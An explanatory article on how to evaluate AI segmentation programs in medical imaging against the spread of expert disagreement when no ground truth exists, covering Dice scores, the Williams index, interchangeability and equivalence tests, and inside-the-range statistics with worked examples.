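# Judging AI decisions against the spread of expert disagreement when no ground truth exists

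## What does it mean to judge an AI when experts disagree and no answer is known to be right?

Evaluators usually score an AI system against answers they know to be correct. For some tasks they have no such answers, and the best available authorities are human experts who disagree. An evaluator can then compare the system's answer with the range of answers the experts give. Researchers developed the statistical methods for this largely in medical imaging, where doctors draw different outlines around the same organ or tumour, and have since applied them to language models.

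A lung nodule is a small spot of denser tissue on a computed tomography (CT) scan that may or may not be cancer. For LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest scans, four experienced radiologists marked the nodules on each of 1,018 scans. *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images* reports that each radiologist first worked without seeing the others' marks, then looked at all four sets and made a final decision alone. They didn't have to agree, so the differences in the collection are those that remained after each radiologist had seen the others' marks. If a program draws a fifth outline that runs inside one radiologist's line at the top of a nodule and outside another's at the bottom, the collection has no true outline to check it against, only the radiologists' four.

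A rater is any person or program that gives an answer on a case. The panel is the group of experts whose answers serve as the comparison. Ground truth is the correct answer to a case, whether or not anyone can observe it. A reference standard is the answer that an evaluation treats as correct, and the evaluation's designers often build it from expert opinions. People in the field sometimes use "ground truth" and "reference standard" interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion.

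### Putting a number on disagreement

When the radiologists trace the nodule, they decide which pixels of the image belong to it, a task called segmentation. Software stores the result as a mask, a grid of the same size as the image with a 1 in every pixel inside the outline and a 0 everywhere else. Anyone can then count how many pixels two outlines share.

The usual measure is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

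Dice(A, B) = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice coefficient measures how much two masks overlap, from 0 when they share no pixels to 1 when they are identical. If one radiologist marks 50 pixels, another marks 40, and 36 pixels are in both masks, the coefficient is 72/90, or 0.80. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Is the winner really the best?* that 92% of the 383 segmentation tasks in research competitions up to the end of 2016 used this measure.

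The Dice formula treats masks A and B alike, and neither has to be the truth. The same calculation can therefore compare an expert with a reference standard, an expert with another expert, or a program with an expert, which makes evaluation possible without an answer key. In the LIDC-IDRI case, *Radiomics feature reproducibility under inter-rater variability in segmentations of CT images* (Haarburger, Müller-Franzes and colleagues, 2020) reported a median Dice of 0.87 between pairs of radiologists and 0.85 between radiologists and a neural network. However, the study accepted an outline from the network only if its Dice with an expert's exceeded 0.3, which removed the worst misses.

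A Dice value means little without the size and shape of the object. Suppose two raters draw squares with the same centre, but one draws every side a pixel further out. Dice is 0.82 for squares 10 and 12 pixels across, and 0.95 for squares 40 and 42 pixels across, although the edges are one pixel apart in both cases. A thin structure can score even lower. If two raters mark the same two-pixel-wide strip but one places it a pixel to the side, half of each marking overlaps and Dice is 0.5.

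### How far experts differ

In *The emerging role of radiation therapists in the contouring of organs*, four observers outlined organs in the chest and upper abdomen. Their mean Dice score was 0.93 for the liver and 0.34 for the left anterior descending artery, a narrow vessel on the surface of the heart. No single figure describes how well doctors agree, so a program that scores 0.80 may be doing badly on one organ and very well on another.

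Agreement also varies widely between images of the same kind of object. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, assembled 2,394 images of skin lesions with at least two masks each, drawn from 15 annotators. The average Dice was above 0.90 on 818 of the images and 0 on 23, where the annotators' masks had no pixels in common. Mean agreement was somewhat lower for malignant lesions, which matter most, than for benign ones (0.75 versus 0.79), though this gap is small compared with the spread within each group.

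The study with the most doctors per image is probably the Contouring Collaborative for Consensus in Radiation Oncology (C3RO), an online challenge that began in 2021. Its 221 participants, three quarters of them practising radiation oncologists, outlined organs and tumour regions for radiotherapy. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* (Wahid, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the data, which cover five patients, each with cancer at a different site. For each site, the organisers chose a group of 4 to 15 "recognized experts" based on their part in writing national guidelines or their scholarly work. *E pluribus unum* (Lin, Wahid and colleagues, 2023) compared the other participants' outlines with a consensus of the experts' outlines. Averaged over structures, individual participants' Dice scores, which measure overlap from 0 to 1,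 ranged from 0.30 to 0.96 on the breast case and from 0.29 to 0.93 on the head and neck case.

Those ranges include trainees and a few people who are not physicians. Wahid, Sahin and colleagues (2024) excluded them in a later analysis, *Associations Between Radiation Oncologist Demographic Factors and Segmentation Similarity Benchmarks*, and counted how many of the remaining outlines came as close to the expert consensus as a typical pair of experts came to each other. The share was 55% for the median healthy organ and 31% for the median tumour-related region. The threshold was the median over expert pairs, so about half of those pairs also fall short of it. The 55% is therefore not worrying, but the 31% looks like a real gap. Years in practice, an academic post and regular treatment of the cancer in question did not consistently predict who would come close. The analysis used only one patient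 per site, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide.

Public benchmarks rarely preserve this variation. Medical imaging teams compete in "challenges", where organisers score every team's program on the same images, and a large share of these take place at the MICCAI conference. *Quantifying Inter-Operator Variability and its Causes for Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2025) examined the 18 segmentation challenges of MICCAI 2023 and found that all 18 supplied a single annotation per image. One clinician drew all the annotations in only two of the challenges. In the other 16, different clinicians outlined different images, so a program could lose marks merely because its style matched one clinician's but not another's. Only six of those 16 gave any figure for how much the clinicians varied. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined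 a broader set of 458 tasks from 2018 to 2023, most of them not segmentation. It found a median of two annotators per case, and no report of variability between or within raters in 74% of tasks.

Maier-Hein and colleagues took the four segmentation tasks from 2015 for which several observers had annotated the images, and ranked the competing programs once for each observer. Changing the observer changed the ranking in 15% of comparisons when programs were ranked by Dice score, and in 62% when they were ranked by a version of the Hausdorff distance, which depends on how far apart two outlines are where they differ most. There were only 13 comparisons, but they show that a leaderboard can partly reflect whose outlines the organisers used.

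Finding out where a program stands within the spread of expert opinion requires more experts than most datasets have. In *Inter-observer variability of manual contour delineation of structures in CT*, Joskowicz, Cohen and colleagues (2018) estimated that groups of two observers captured on average 37% of the variability in outlines, groups of three 53% and groups of five 72%.

### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

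Researchers who compare AI decisions with expert judgments often say that their task has no ground truth. The phrase can describe at least three situations, and the value of the comparison differs among them.

Sometimes a true answer exists but nobody observed it. A nodule in a patient's chest had a physical extent on the day of the scan, but the scan recorded it only as a grid of grey values. A radiologist's outline is therefore an estimate of a real quantity, and it can be millimetres off even though nobody will ever know. In such cases, agreement with a panel of radiologists serves as a stand-in for accuracy.

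In other cases someone could learn the truth with extra work or by waiting. For *Non-contrast and contrast enhanced computed tomography radiomics in preoperative discrimination*, a pathologist examined lung nodules after surgeons had removed them and recorded the type of each. *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules* concerns nodules that either persist or disappear. A later scan can settle which, even though readers' pairwise agreement on the nodules' visible features ranged from 47% to 95%. An evaluator can then check expert judgments against the truth for at least some patients. These patients will seldom be a fair sample, since surgeons do not remove nodules that look harmless. The truth may also be available for only some questions. In the surgical study, the pathologist established each nodule's type, but there was no ground truth for its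 outline on the scan, which one radiologist drew and a second confirmed.

Sometimes no fact independent of people's judgement settles the matter. Radiation oncologists outline both the visible tumour and a clinical target volume, which includes surrounding tissue where cancer cells too few to see may have spread. A perfect microscope could show where the cells are, but it couldn't settle how small a chance of finding them justifies irradiating the tissue. If that question has a right answer, it has to come from the reasons and priorities of the people concerned, so the panel's judgements about it are not estimates of an independent fact.

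Researchers who build segmentation models tend to sort cases of expert disagreement into two groups, though there are three distinct situations. *Label Filling via Mixed Supervision for Medical Image Segmentation from Noisy Annotations* (2024) divides earlier methods by whether they assume a single true label. Those that assume one treat disagreement as noise and try to remove it, while the others train the model to reproduce it. Either choice makes a substantive claim about the task that the masks alone cannot confirm.

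### Why experts disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement is a mistake by a rater, such as overlooking a lesion, marking something that is not one, or putting the wrong label on a correct outline. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) lists missing targets, additional targets and confused class labels among the errors in six datasets with several raters per image. Mistakes may also explain some of the 23 skin images with a Dice of 0, because a blurred edge alone is unlikely to produce two masks that don't overlap at all.

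A rater with a habitual style or threshold, by contrast, would draw the same outline again tomorrow. In *Effects of interobserver and interdisciplinary segmentation variabilities on CT-based radiomics*, three radiologists and three radiation oncologists outlined the same pancreatic tumours. The oncologists' volumes averaged 54.1 cubic centimetres, about 50% larger than the radiologists' average of 35.6.

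Another cause of disagreement is ambiguous evidence, where the image does not contain enough information to fix the answer. A nodule that touches the wall of the lung has nearly the same brightness as the wall, and *Segmentation of Juxtapleural Pulmonary Nodules Using a Robust Surface Estimate* notes that even radiologists find its true outline hard to determine. The skin lesions also support this explanation. Abhishek and colleagues trained a model to predict from the image alone how well the annotators would agree, and its average error was 0.108 on the Dice scale. If disagreement came only from careless or idiosyncratic annotators, it should not be predictable from the image.

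The last cause of disagreement is a difference in values. Suppose two oncologists agree on every fact, including a one in twenty chance that a lymph node contains cancer. One includes the node in the target volume because she most fears a recurrence, and the other leaves it out because he is more concerned about lasting damage to nearby healthy tissue. Such a decision is value-laden, meaning that informed people differ on it because they value the possible outcomes differently.

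In practice the causes of disagreement overlap, and a mask doesn't show why the expert drew it that way. The gap between the two specialties on pancreatic tumours looks like habit, but that habit may well include an unstated value judgement, because oncologists plan treatment and have reason to worry about the tumour tissue they leave out.

Raters' errors can be random scatter or bias. Suppose three nodules are each exactly 10 millimetres wide. A rater who measures 9, 11 and 10 shows scatter, and the errors average out to zero. A rater who measures 12 every time has a bias of 2 millimetres, and measuring more nodules won't reduce it. Pooling several raters also reduces scatter, but it cancels one rater's bias only if others lean the other way. Both outcomes appear in C3RO. For most structures, Lin and colleagues needed to combine only two to five non-experts to match the experts' level of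 agreement. For the high-risk target volume in the head and neck case, even the combined outline of all the non-experts fell short, covering a larger area than the experts' did. The experts could also share a bias, which comparing them with one another would not reveal.

### What to compare the machine with

An evaluator who has a panel of experts but no answer key can compare an AI system with four things. The first is the experts' pairwise agreement, and the system passes if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another. The second is the range of their answers. In image segmentation, for example, an outline passes if it includes all the tissue that every expert marked and excludes the tissue that none did. The third is a truth inferred from the experts' answers. *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)* (Warfield, Zou and Wells, 2004) introduced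 the standard algorithm for this in segmentation, which estimates the hidden outline and each rater's reliability together. The fourth is the whole distribution of expert answers, which a system matches if it produces the same answers as the panel in the same proportions.

All four yield a number that looks like a grade. The network that scored 0.85 on the lung nodules was trained on radiologists' outlines from the same collection. It may find the edge of a nodule nearly as well as a radiologist does, or it may have learned where those particular radiologists tend to draw the outline. The score would be 0.85 either way, so it can't show which of these the network learned.

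## How can a machine be tested against a panel without a reference answer?

If a machine's outlines differ from the experts' no more than the experts' outlines differ among themselves, replacing an expert with the machine would not increase disagreement. Statisticians call this interchangeability and have developed several ways to test for it.

More familiar statistics tend to mislead here. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (Omoumi and Obuchowski, 2021) discusses four studies that tried to show that a shorter spinal MRI examination could replace the usual one. One of them treated the usual examination's findings as true and scored the shorter one against them. This method exaggerates a new test's accuracy because the new test often makes the same errors as the old one. It also marks the new test wrong whenever it is right and the old one is not.

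Correlation-type coefficients have a different flaw. They rise when the subjects vary more, even if the raters are no closer to each other (Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber, 2007, *Assessing Individual Agreement*). Two raters who typically differ by 2 millimetres can score near 1 on nodules between 5 and 30 millimetres wide, but near 0 on nodules between 9 and 11.

### The Williams index

In 1976 Williams proposed an index that compares one rater's agreement with a group to the agreement inside the group. For a machine and k experts it is

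WI = [ (1/k) Σᵢ s(M, Eᵢ) ] / [ (2 / (k(k − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ s(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) ]

where M is the machine's mask, E₁ to Eₖ are the experts' masks, and s is a measure of similarity such as Dice. The numerator is the machine's average similarity to an expert. The denominator is the average similarity over all pairs of experts.

Suppose three experts outline a tumour. The Dice score is 0.80 between experts 1 and 2, 0.78 between experts 1 and 3, and 0.82 between experts 2 and 3, an average of 0.80. The machine scores 0.76, 0.79 and 0.79 against the three experts, an average of 0.78. The index is 0.78/0.80, or 0.975, so the machine agrees with the experts slightly less well than they agree with one another. A value above 1 would mean that it agrees with them better than they agree with one another. *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection* (Ronchetti,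 Jud and colleagues, 2019) used the index this way to judge software that measures the thickness of a layer of blood vessels behind the retina.

Chalana and Kim extended the index to outlines in 1997, using the average distance between two boundaries. Since a larger distance means less agreement, their formula uses 1/distance as the similarity. They also proposed a percent statistic, which counts how often the machine's boundary falls within the experts' range. *Anatomy packing with hierarchical segments* applied the extended index to lung nodules. It measures the distance from each point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, does the same in the other direction, and averages the results.

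Taking reciprocals also makes close matches count for more than distant ones. Suppose three experts' outlines are each 3 millimetres apart, and the machine's outline is 2 millimetres from one expert's and 4 from each of the other two. The machine's average distance from the experts is 3.3 millimetres, which is greater than their average distance from one another. But the average of the reciprocals is one third in both cases, so the index is exactly 1.

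A single image gives little evidence, so evaluators compute the index over a set of images, with a confidence interval. One way to get the interval is the jackknife, which recomputes the index with each image left out in turn and estimates the uncertainty from how much the results vary. *Automatic segmentation method of pelvic floor levator hiatus in ultrasound* (2017) compared several neural networks with three human operators and used the usual decision rule. If the 95% interval contains 1.0, the test has not rejected the hypothesis that the machine agrees with the operators as well as they agree with one another. This doesn't show that the machine is as good as an operator, though many readers will take it that way.

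### An idea from drug regulation

Drug regulators have a similar problem when a manufacturer changes the formulation of a medicine. *Statistical Issues in Bioequivalance* (Senn, 2001) describes the standard procedure, in which each subject takes both formulations and the analyst compares how much of the drug reached the bloodstream. The estimated ratio must meet limits set beforehand, customarily 0.8 and 1.25. This procedure compares averages, and two formulations with equal averages could still behave differently in the same patient.

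Individual bioequivalence is a stricter requirement that deals with this. As Barnhart and colleagues explain, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in its 2001 guidance compared the squared difference between a patient's responses to the new and old formulations with the squared difference between the same patient's responses to two doses of the old one. The FDA set a limit of 2.4948 on the scaled excess of the first over the second, which allows the first to be about 2.25 times the second. Even in drug regulation, then, "equivalent" means equivalent within a tolerance that can be generous.

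Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, brought the idea to radiology. Their individual equivalence index is

γ = E(Y_T − Y_R)² − E(Y_R − Y_R′)²

where Y_T is the new method's measurement of a patient, Y_R and Y_R′ are two measurements of that patient by the existing method, and E is the average over patients. If γ is zero, switching methods adds nothing to the disagreement that already exists.

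For categories, such as the size of a replacement heart valve, Obuchowski and colleagues used the percentage of disagreements instead of squared differences. A semi-automated method chose the same valve size as a manual measurement in 87.6% of cases, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how often two manual measurements match. After making that comparison, they estimated that switching to the semi-automated method would increase the frequency of disagreement by between 1.7% and 12.2%. Researchers have since used related indices to compare AI readings with human ones, including readings of the heart's pumping function in *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* and of children's skeletal maturity in *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort*.

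Obuchowski and colleagues also show that the index splits into parts:

γ = (μ_T − μ_R)² + σ²_T − σ²_R

Here μ is the mean of each method's measurements and σ² is their variance. A new method whose measurements vary less than the old one's can therefore be somewhat biased and still count as interchangeable. This allowance, which they present as small, may be large for software, because a program usually gives the same answer every time it runs on the same image. Suppose experts' measurements of a nodule have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, and a program reads exactly 2 millimetres too high every time. Then γ = 4 + 0 − 4 = 0, and the program counts as interchangeable with the experts. But the experts' errors would push some patients over a treatment threshold and others under it, while the program's errors would only push patients over it.

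### The FDA researchers' test for outlines

A group at the FDA adapted the index to segmentation. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, had two complaints about the usual practice of scoring a program against a consensus outline. Nobody knows whether the consensus is right, and nobody has a good reason for demanding a Dice of, say, 0.80 instead of 0.75. They therefore replaced the squared difference in the index with 1 − Dice, a measure of dissimilarity:

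δ = mean of [1 − Dice(machine, expert)] − mean of [1 − Dice(expert, expert)]

δ is the machine's average dissimilarity to the experts minus the experts' average dissimilarity to one another, calculated for each image and then averaged over all images. In the example with three experts, the two averages are 0.22 and 0.20, so δ is 0.02. The Williams index instead divides the machine's average agreement with the experts by their average agreement with one another, which gives 0.78 / 0.80, or 0.975. The choice between the two measures matters most when agreement is low. If the experts agreed with one another at only 0.30 and the machine agreed with them at 0.28, δ would still be 0.02, but the Williams index would fall to 0.933.

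Computing δ one expert at a time gives the same result. Expert 1's average Dice with the other two experts is 0.79, and the machine's Dice with expert 1 is 0.76, a gap of 0.03. The gaps for experts 2 and 3 are 0.02 and 0.01, so δ, the average of the three gaps, is 0.02. The individual gaps are worth reporting because they show whether the machine is equally far from every expert or unusually far from one. The alternative annotator test, developed later for language models, also works one expert at a time.

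Hu and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for δ to decide whether a machine passes. If the whole interval is above zero, the machine agrees with the panel significantly less than the panel's members agree with each other. If the interval includes zero, the difference is not significant.

They checked the test in two sets of simulations. The first generated Dice scores directly from a probability distribution, for 400 images and two or three experts, under 1,288 combinations of averages, spreads and correlations. When the machine's average Dice with the experts equalled the experts' average with each other, the test wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time, as designed. When the averages differed by 0.05 or more, it almost never missed the difference, though a gap of 0.05 is easy to detect with 400 images.

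The second set of simulations used actual shapes, starting with circles as the true outlines. Software stretched or shrank each circle by up to 5, 10 or 15%, shifted it by up to 0, 2 or 3 pixels, and roughened its edge to produce outlines for a machine and for panels of 3, 5, 7 or 9 experts, on 100, 250 or 750 images. When the machine and the experts had the same distortion settings, the test wrongly found a difference in 6.5% of runs on average, with a range of 3% to 10% across settings. When they had different settings, it missed the difference in 7.2% of runs on average. The miss rate was about 1% for panels whose outlines were never shifted and 13% for panels whose outlines shifted by up to 3 pixels. Larger panels and more images both reduced it.

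Hu and colleagues applied the test to the LIDC-IDRI chest scans, which four radiologists had marked. They trained a common type of segmentation network on 70% of the patients and tested it on one image from each of 124 others. They used only nodules on which every pair of radiologists' markings overlapped by at least one pixel. The radiologists' average Dice with one another was 0.762, and the network's average Dice with them was 0.690. The difference was 0.072, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.086, so the network was not interchangeable with the radiologists. The researchers built the network only to illustrate the method, so its score doesn't show how well such networks can perform. The radiologists' average of 0.762 is well below the median of 0.87 that Haarburger and colleagues reported for the same collection, which suggests that the standard a machine has to meet depends heavily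 on how a study selects and processes its images.

### "No difference found" is not equivalence

The lung network failed because its whole interval was above zero. An interval can include zero because the machine is close to the experts, or because the study has too few images to detect a difference.

We can work out how much this matters from the lung result. The width of its interval, from 124 images, implies that the difference between the machine and the panel had a standard deviation of about 0.08 across images. The table shows how the result would change as the number of images grows for another machine with an observed δ of 0.02 and the same standard deviation. The last column applies the remedy described later, which requires the whole interval to lie below a margin, here 0.05.

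| Images | 95% interval for δ | Test for any difference | Test against a margin of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.030 to 0.070 | passes | fails |
| 50 | −0.002 to 0.042 | passes | passes |
| 124 | 0.006 to 0.034 | fails | passes |
| 1,000 | 0.015 to 0.025 | fails | passes |

The machine is the same in every row, but under the test for any difference it passes in the small studies and fails in the large ones. A developer can therefore improve the chance of passing by collecting fewer images. Some real studies are very small. *A fast and fully-automated deep-learning approach for accurate hemorrhage segmentation* compared a network with three experts on 10 test images of bleeding in the brain. It planned to conclude that the network performs at expert level if the human–human and human–machine agreement scores came from the same distribution. A difference between the distributions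 would be hard to detect with only 10 images.

Hu and colleagues warn that an interval containing zero does not show that the machine and the panel are the same, but say they chose a null hypothesis of no difference "for simplicity", following FDA guidance on clinical trials. I think the analogy with trials causes the problem, because the incentives are reversed. A small study makes the null hypothesis harder to reject. That hurts the sponsor of an ordinary drug trial, who wants to reject the hypothesis that the drug has no effect, but helps the developer of a segmentation program, who wants to keep the hypothesis that the program is no different from the experts.

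The index they adapted put the burden of proof on the new method instead. In Obuchowski and colleagues' version, the null hypothesis is that γ exceeds a limit chosen while planning the study, and the new method passes only if the data reject it. Omoumi and Obuchowski likewise advise investigators to define the largest acceptable difference beforehand and to recruit enough patients to test it. The method then fails if the study is too small, as the first row of the table shows, but a trivial difference does not make it fail in a large study.

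Handa, Faria and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*. They tested whether doctors could measure the slope of a child's hip socket on an X-ray taken with the legs turned outwards instead of the standard front view. Four readers measured both views of 100 children twice. The mean squared difference was 10.1 between different readings of the front view and 14.4 between readings of the two different views. The square root of the excess, 4.3, is 2.07°. Its upper confidence bound was 2.34°, below the 3° margin the researchers had set in advance, so the views passed the test.

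The index of 2.07° corresponds to a rise in the root-mean-square difference from 3.2° to 3.8°, so the extra disagreement a doctor would notice is only 0.6°, not 2.07°. A margin of 3° on the index would have allowed the root-mean-square difference to rise to 4.4°. Anyone who sets a margin on the index should do this conversion first.

A margin also needs a justification. Handa and colleagues chose theirs by consensus, partly because it was stricter than the measurement errors of 4.5° and 5° that earlier authors had considered acceptable. There is much less basis for choosing a Dice margin. Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid an arbitrary Dice cutoff. Even if zero seems a natural target for δ, somebody still has to decide how much additional disagreement would harm patients, because no finite study can show that δ is exactly zero.

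### Different errors with the same average

Even a well-chosen margin applies only to the average, and a machine can match the experts' average while making quite different errors.

In one of Hu and colleagues' simulated cases, the experts' Dice scores with one another averaged 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so they hardly ever fell below 0.65. The machine's scores with the experts also averaged 0.75, but with a standard deviation of 0.175, so about one in ten would be below 0.5 on the distribution the simulation used. The test found no difference in about 95% of runs. This result is correct by the researchers' definition, which counts a machine as agreeing with the panel when the averages are equal. A hospital would probably still object to replacing the experts with this program, because it would do badly on about one patient in ten and they almost never do.

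*A new permutation-based method for assessing agreement between two observers* (2012) defines equivalence more strictly, treating two observers as individually equivalent only if their readings have identical distributions for every subject. Evaluators can rarely check this because it requires repeated readings of each case. Comparing the spread and the worst cases as well as the means would come closer to this standard with little extra work.

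Masks with similar Dice scores can also have errors in different places. In the simulations with distorted circles, one pattern of distortion gave an average Dice of 0.88 and another gave 0.87, and the test often failed to tell such patterns apart. Hu and colleagues argue that a difference of 0.01 is unlikely to matter in practice. That is reasonable for circles stretched by slightly different amounts, but two masks with the same Dice can differ in important ways. Suppose a tumour covers 1,000 pixels and two programs each mark 900 of them and nothing else. Both get a Dice of 0.947, even if one misses a thin rim all the way round and the other misses a single 100-pixel extension towards an artery. Ronchetti and colleagues illustrate the same point with a drawing of two outlines that get the same high Dice, although one follows an ellipse well and the other follows it badly.

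*Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance* (Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to a second measure, the Hausdorff distance, which reflects the largest gap and would therefore detect the missing extension. In simulations with panels of two to nine experts and between 100 and 500 images, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5% in most settings. In some cases where one measure often missed a difference between machine and panel, the other detected it more reliably. Requiring a machine to pass on both measures will catch more problems than using Dice alone, although each measure then needs its own margin.

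### When the panel agrees poorly

All of these tests judge the machine relative to the panel, so a panel whose members disagree widely is easy to match. In *Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation on non-contrast CT*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2023) trained a network to outline brain tissue damaged by a stroke, which is hard to see on an ordinary CT scan. They trained it on the outlines of expert A, the most experienced of three neuroradiologists. They then tested whether the network agreed with experts B and C about as well as A did, using 32 patients the network had not seen.

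The study set a non-inferiority margin of 0.20 on the Dice scale, which the researchers derived from the experts' own variability, and the network passed comfortably. Its Dice with expert B was 0.56, compared with 0.47 between A and B, and its Dice with expert C was 0.36, compared with 0.25 between A and C. But the experts were far apart. The median volume of damaged tissue was 13 millilitres according to A, 14 according to B and 2 according to C. Because the Dice between A and C was only 0.25, a network that scored slightly above 0.05 against C could have counted as non-inferior on that comparison, with enough patients. The actual network did much better, so the conclusion that it matched these experts holds, but the test does not show whether matching them is good enough for deciding on treatment.

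A single erratic expert can have a large effect on both measures. Suppose expert 3 in the earlier example is replaced by a careless one whose Dice with everyone, including the machine, is 0.50. The experts' pairwise scores are now 0.80, 0.50 and 0.50, which average 0.60. The machine's scores are 0.76, 0.79 and 0.50, which average 0.68. The Williams index rises from 0.975 to 1.14 and δ falls from 0.02 to −0.08, so the machine now appears to agree with the experts better than they agree with each other, even though its outlines have not changed. This happens because the careless expert is involved in two of the three expert pairs but only one of the three machine comparisons, and so lowers the experts' average more than the machine's.

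This is a good reason to publish the panel's own agreement next to δ and to repeat the analysis leaving out each expert in turn. Choosing experts because they agree would not solve the problem, and Hu and colleagues caution against recruiting a panel from one institution with identical training, since that level of agreement would be unrealistic in wider practice. Their method also treats the panel as fixed, so the confidence interval accounts for chance in the selection of images but not of experts. The interval of 0.058 to 0.086 for the lung network therefore applies to the radiologists who drew those outlines, and another panel might give a different result.

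A machine can also fail this test because it avoids an error that all the experts share. In a blinded comparison by Han, Zhu and colleagues, physicians consistently preferred an AI system's outlines of tumours that had spread to the brain, and the researchers concluded that overlap scores depend too much on whose outlines serve as the reference. Preference is also fallible, since physicians may favour smooth outlines over accurate ones. But it lets them rate a machine's outline above an expert's, whereas δ measures only how far apart the two are.

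## What does it take to fall inside the range of expert answers?

An evaluator can check in each case whether the machine's answer lies within the span of the experts' answers, known as the inter-observer range, instead of averaging disagreement over many cases. If four radiologists measure a nodule as 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres wide, a program's measurement is within their range if it is anywhere from 9 to 12 millimetres.

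An outline has no lowest or highest value, so "inside" needs another definition. Chalana and Kim treated each outline as a single point. An outline traced with 100 dots has 200 coordinates, so it is a point in 200-dimensional space. The machine's outline is inside the range if its point lies in the convex hull of the experts' points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is a triangle, and for numbers on a line, it is the stretch from the lowest to the highest. Chalana and Kim's percent statistic is the share of cases in which the machine falls inside the range.

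Taken literally, this definition would exclude nearly every outline, including those of other experts. The hull of four points has at most three dimensions, so a fifth point in a 200-dimensional space has practically no chance of landing in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a new point almost never belongs to the hull once there are more dimensions than points. Even enormous panels might not help. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) reduced each of 50,000 images of handwritten digits to 30 random combinations of its pixels. To the nearest per cent, 0% of 10,000 new digits fell inside the hull.

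In practice Chalana and Kim used a shortcut based on distances. The machine's outline M counts as inside if

maxᵢ D(M, Eᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ<ⱼ D(Eᵢ, Eⱼ)

where E₁ to Eₙ are the experts' outlines and D is the distance between two outlines, such as the average gap between corresponding points. In words, the machine must be no farther from any expert than the two most distant experts are from each other. For single numbers this gives the same result as before, since only widths from 9 to 12 are within 3 millimetres of all four readings. For outlines it is more lenient than the hull, and experts can pass it.

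### How often another expert would pass

Suppose the machine's answer is one more draw from the same distribution as the experts' answers. Chalana and Kim expected it to fall inside the range of n experts with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for four experts. Alberola-López, Martin-Fernandez and Ruiz-Alzola (2004), in *Comments on: A Methodology for Evaluation of Boundary Detection Algorithms on Medical Images*, showed that the correct probability is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 60% for four experts.

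For single numbers, the proof sorts all n + 1 answers, including the machine's. The machine's answer is as likely as any other to be the lowest, with probability 1/(n + 1), and the same is true for the highest. Either position puts it outside the experts' range, so it falls outside with probability 2/(n + 1). The probability of falling inside would be n/(n + 1) if only one end of the range counted.

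The proof for outlines uses the n(n + 1)/2 pairs that can be formed from n + 1 outlines, each equally likely to be the pair that is farthest apart. The machine belongs to n of these pairs, so its chance of being in the most distant one is again 2/(n + 1). If it is in that pair, it is farther from one expert than any two experts are from each other, so it falls outside the experts' range. If it isn't, the most distant pair consists of two experts, and the machine falls inside the range. With four experts, the machine belongs to four of the ten pairs, so it has a 60% chance of falling inside.

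| Experts on the panel | Chance of being inside, as first published | Correct chance | Chance of being inside on all of 20 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 in a million |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 39 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 36% |

The last column assumes that the cases are independent. If a hospital required a program to stay inside the range of four experts on all 20 test cases, a fifth expert would almost certainly fail the same test. A program that passed would probably be staying closer to the middle than experts do. Alberola-López and colleagues see no reason to fail a machine for that, and recommend a one-sided test, which rejects a machine only if it falls inside the range too rarely. This is sensible when the experts' errors scatter around one true answer, because answers near the middle are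 then likely to be close to it.

The correction changed several published results. Chalana and Kim had tested a boundary-finding program on ultrasound images of hearts and fetuses, making nine comparisons with both the percent statistic and the Williams index. In three of them, the program passed on the index but failed on the percent statistic, and they concluded that the percent statistic was very stringent. For the outer boundary of the heart, the 95% interval for the share of cases inside the expert range was 52.7% to 70.0%. The share was 48.5% (33.9% to 63.1%) for the width of the fetal head and 51.4% (37.3% to 65.5%) for the circumference of the abdomen. All three intervals exclude 80%, the value used in the original test, but include the correct value, 60%. With the correction, the program passes all three comparisons, and the two methods agree on all nine.

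These passes are weak evidence that the program drew like an expert. With 44 heart images and a 5% significance level, a program passes the one-sided test if its outlines fall inside the experts' range on at least roughly 48% of the images. A program with a true rate of 38%, far below a real expert's 60%, would still pass about one time in ten. Distinguishing a true rate of 54% from 60% nine times out of ten would take about 580 images. Alberola-López and colleagues also note that nobody knows how bad an outline has to be to lower the rate by a given amount. They suggest having one expert draw deliberately deformed outlines and the other experts decide which they would accept, then counting how many fall inside the range.

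Other case-by-case counts also need to be compared with the result expected from an additional expert. *Benchmarking Deep Learning for NSCLC PET/CT Segmentation* compared a network with three nuclear medicine experts who had outlined lung tumours. In 68% of cases, the network's agreement with the experts exceeded the "human inter-observer baseline", the average Dice score between pairs of experts. If that baseline was calculated separately for each case, a fourth expert just like the other three could exceed it in anywhere from 25% to 75% of cases, because among any four raters who don't all agree equally well, at least one and at most three agree with the rest more than average. The 68% therefore doesn't show that the network did better than another doctor would have.

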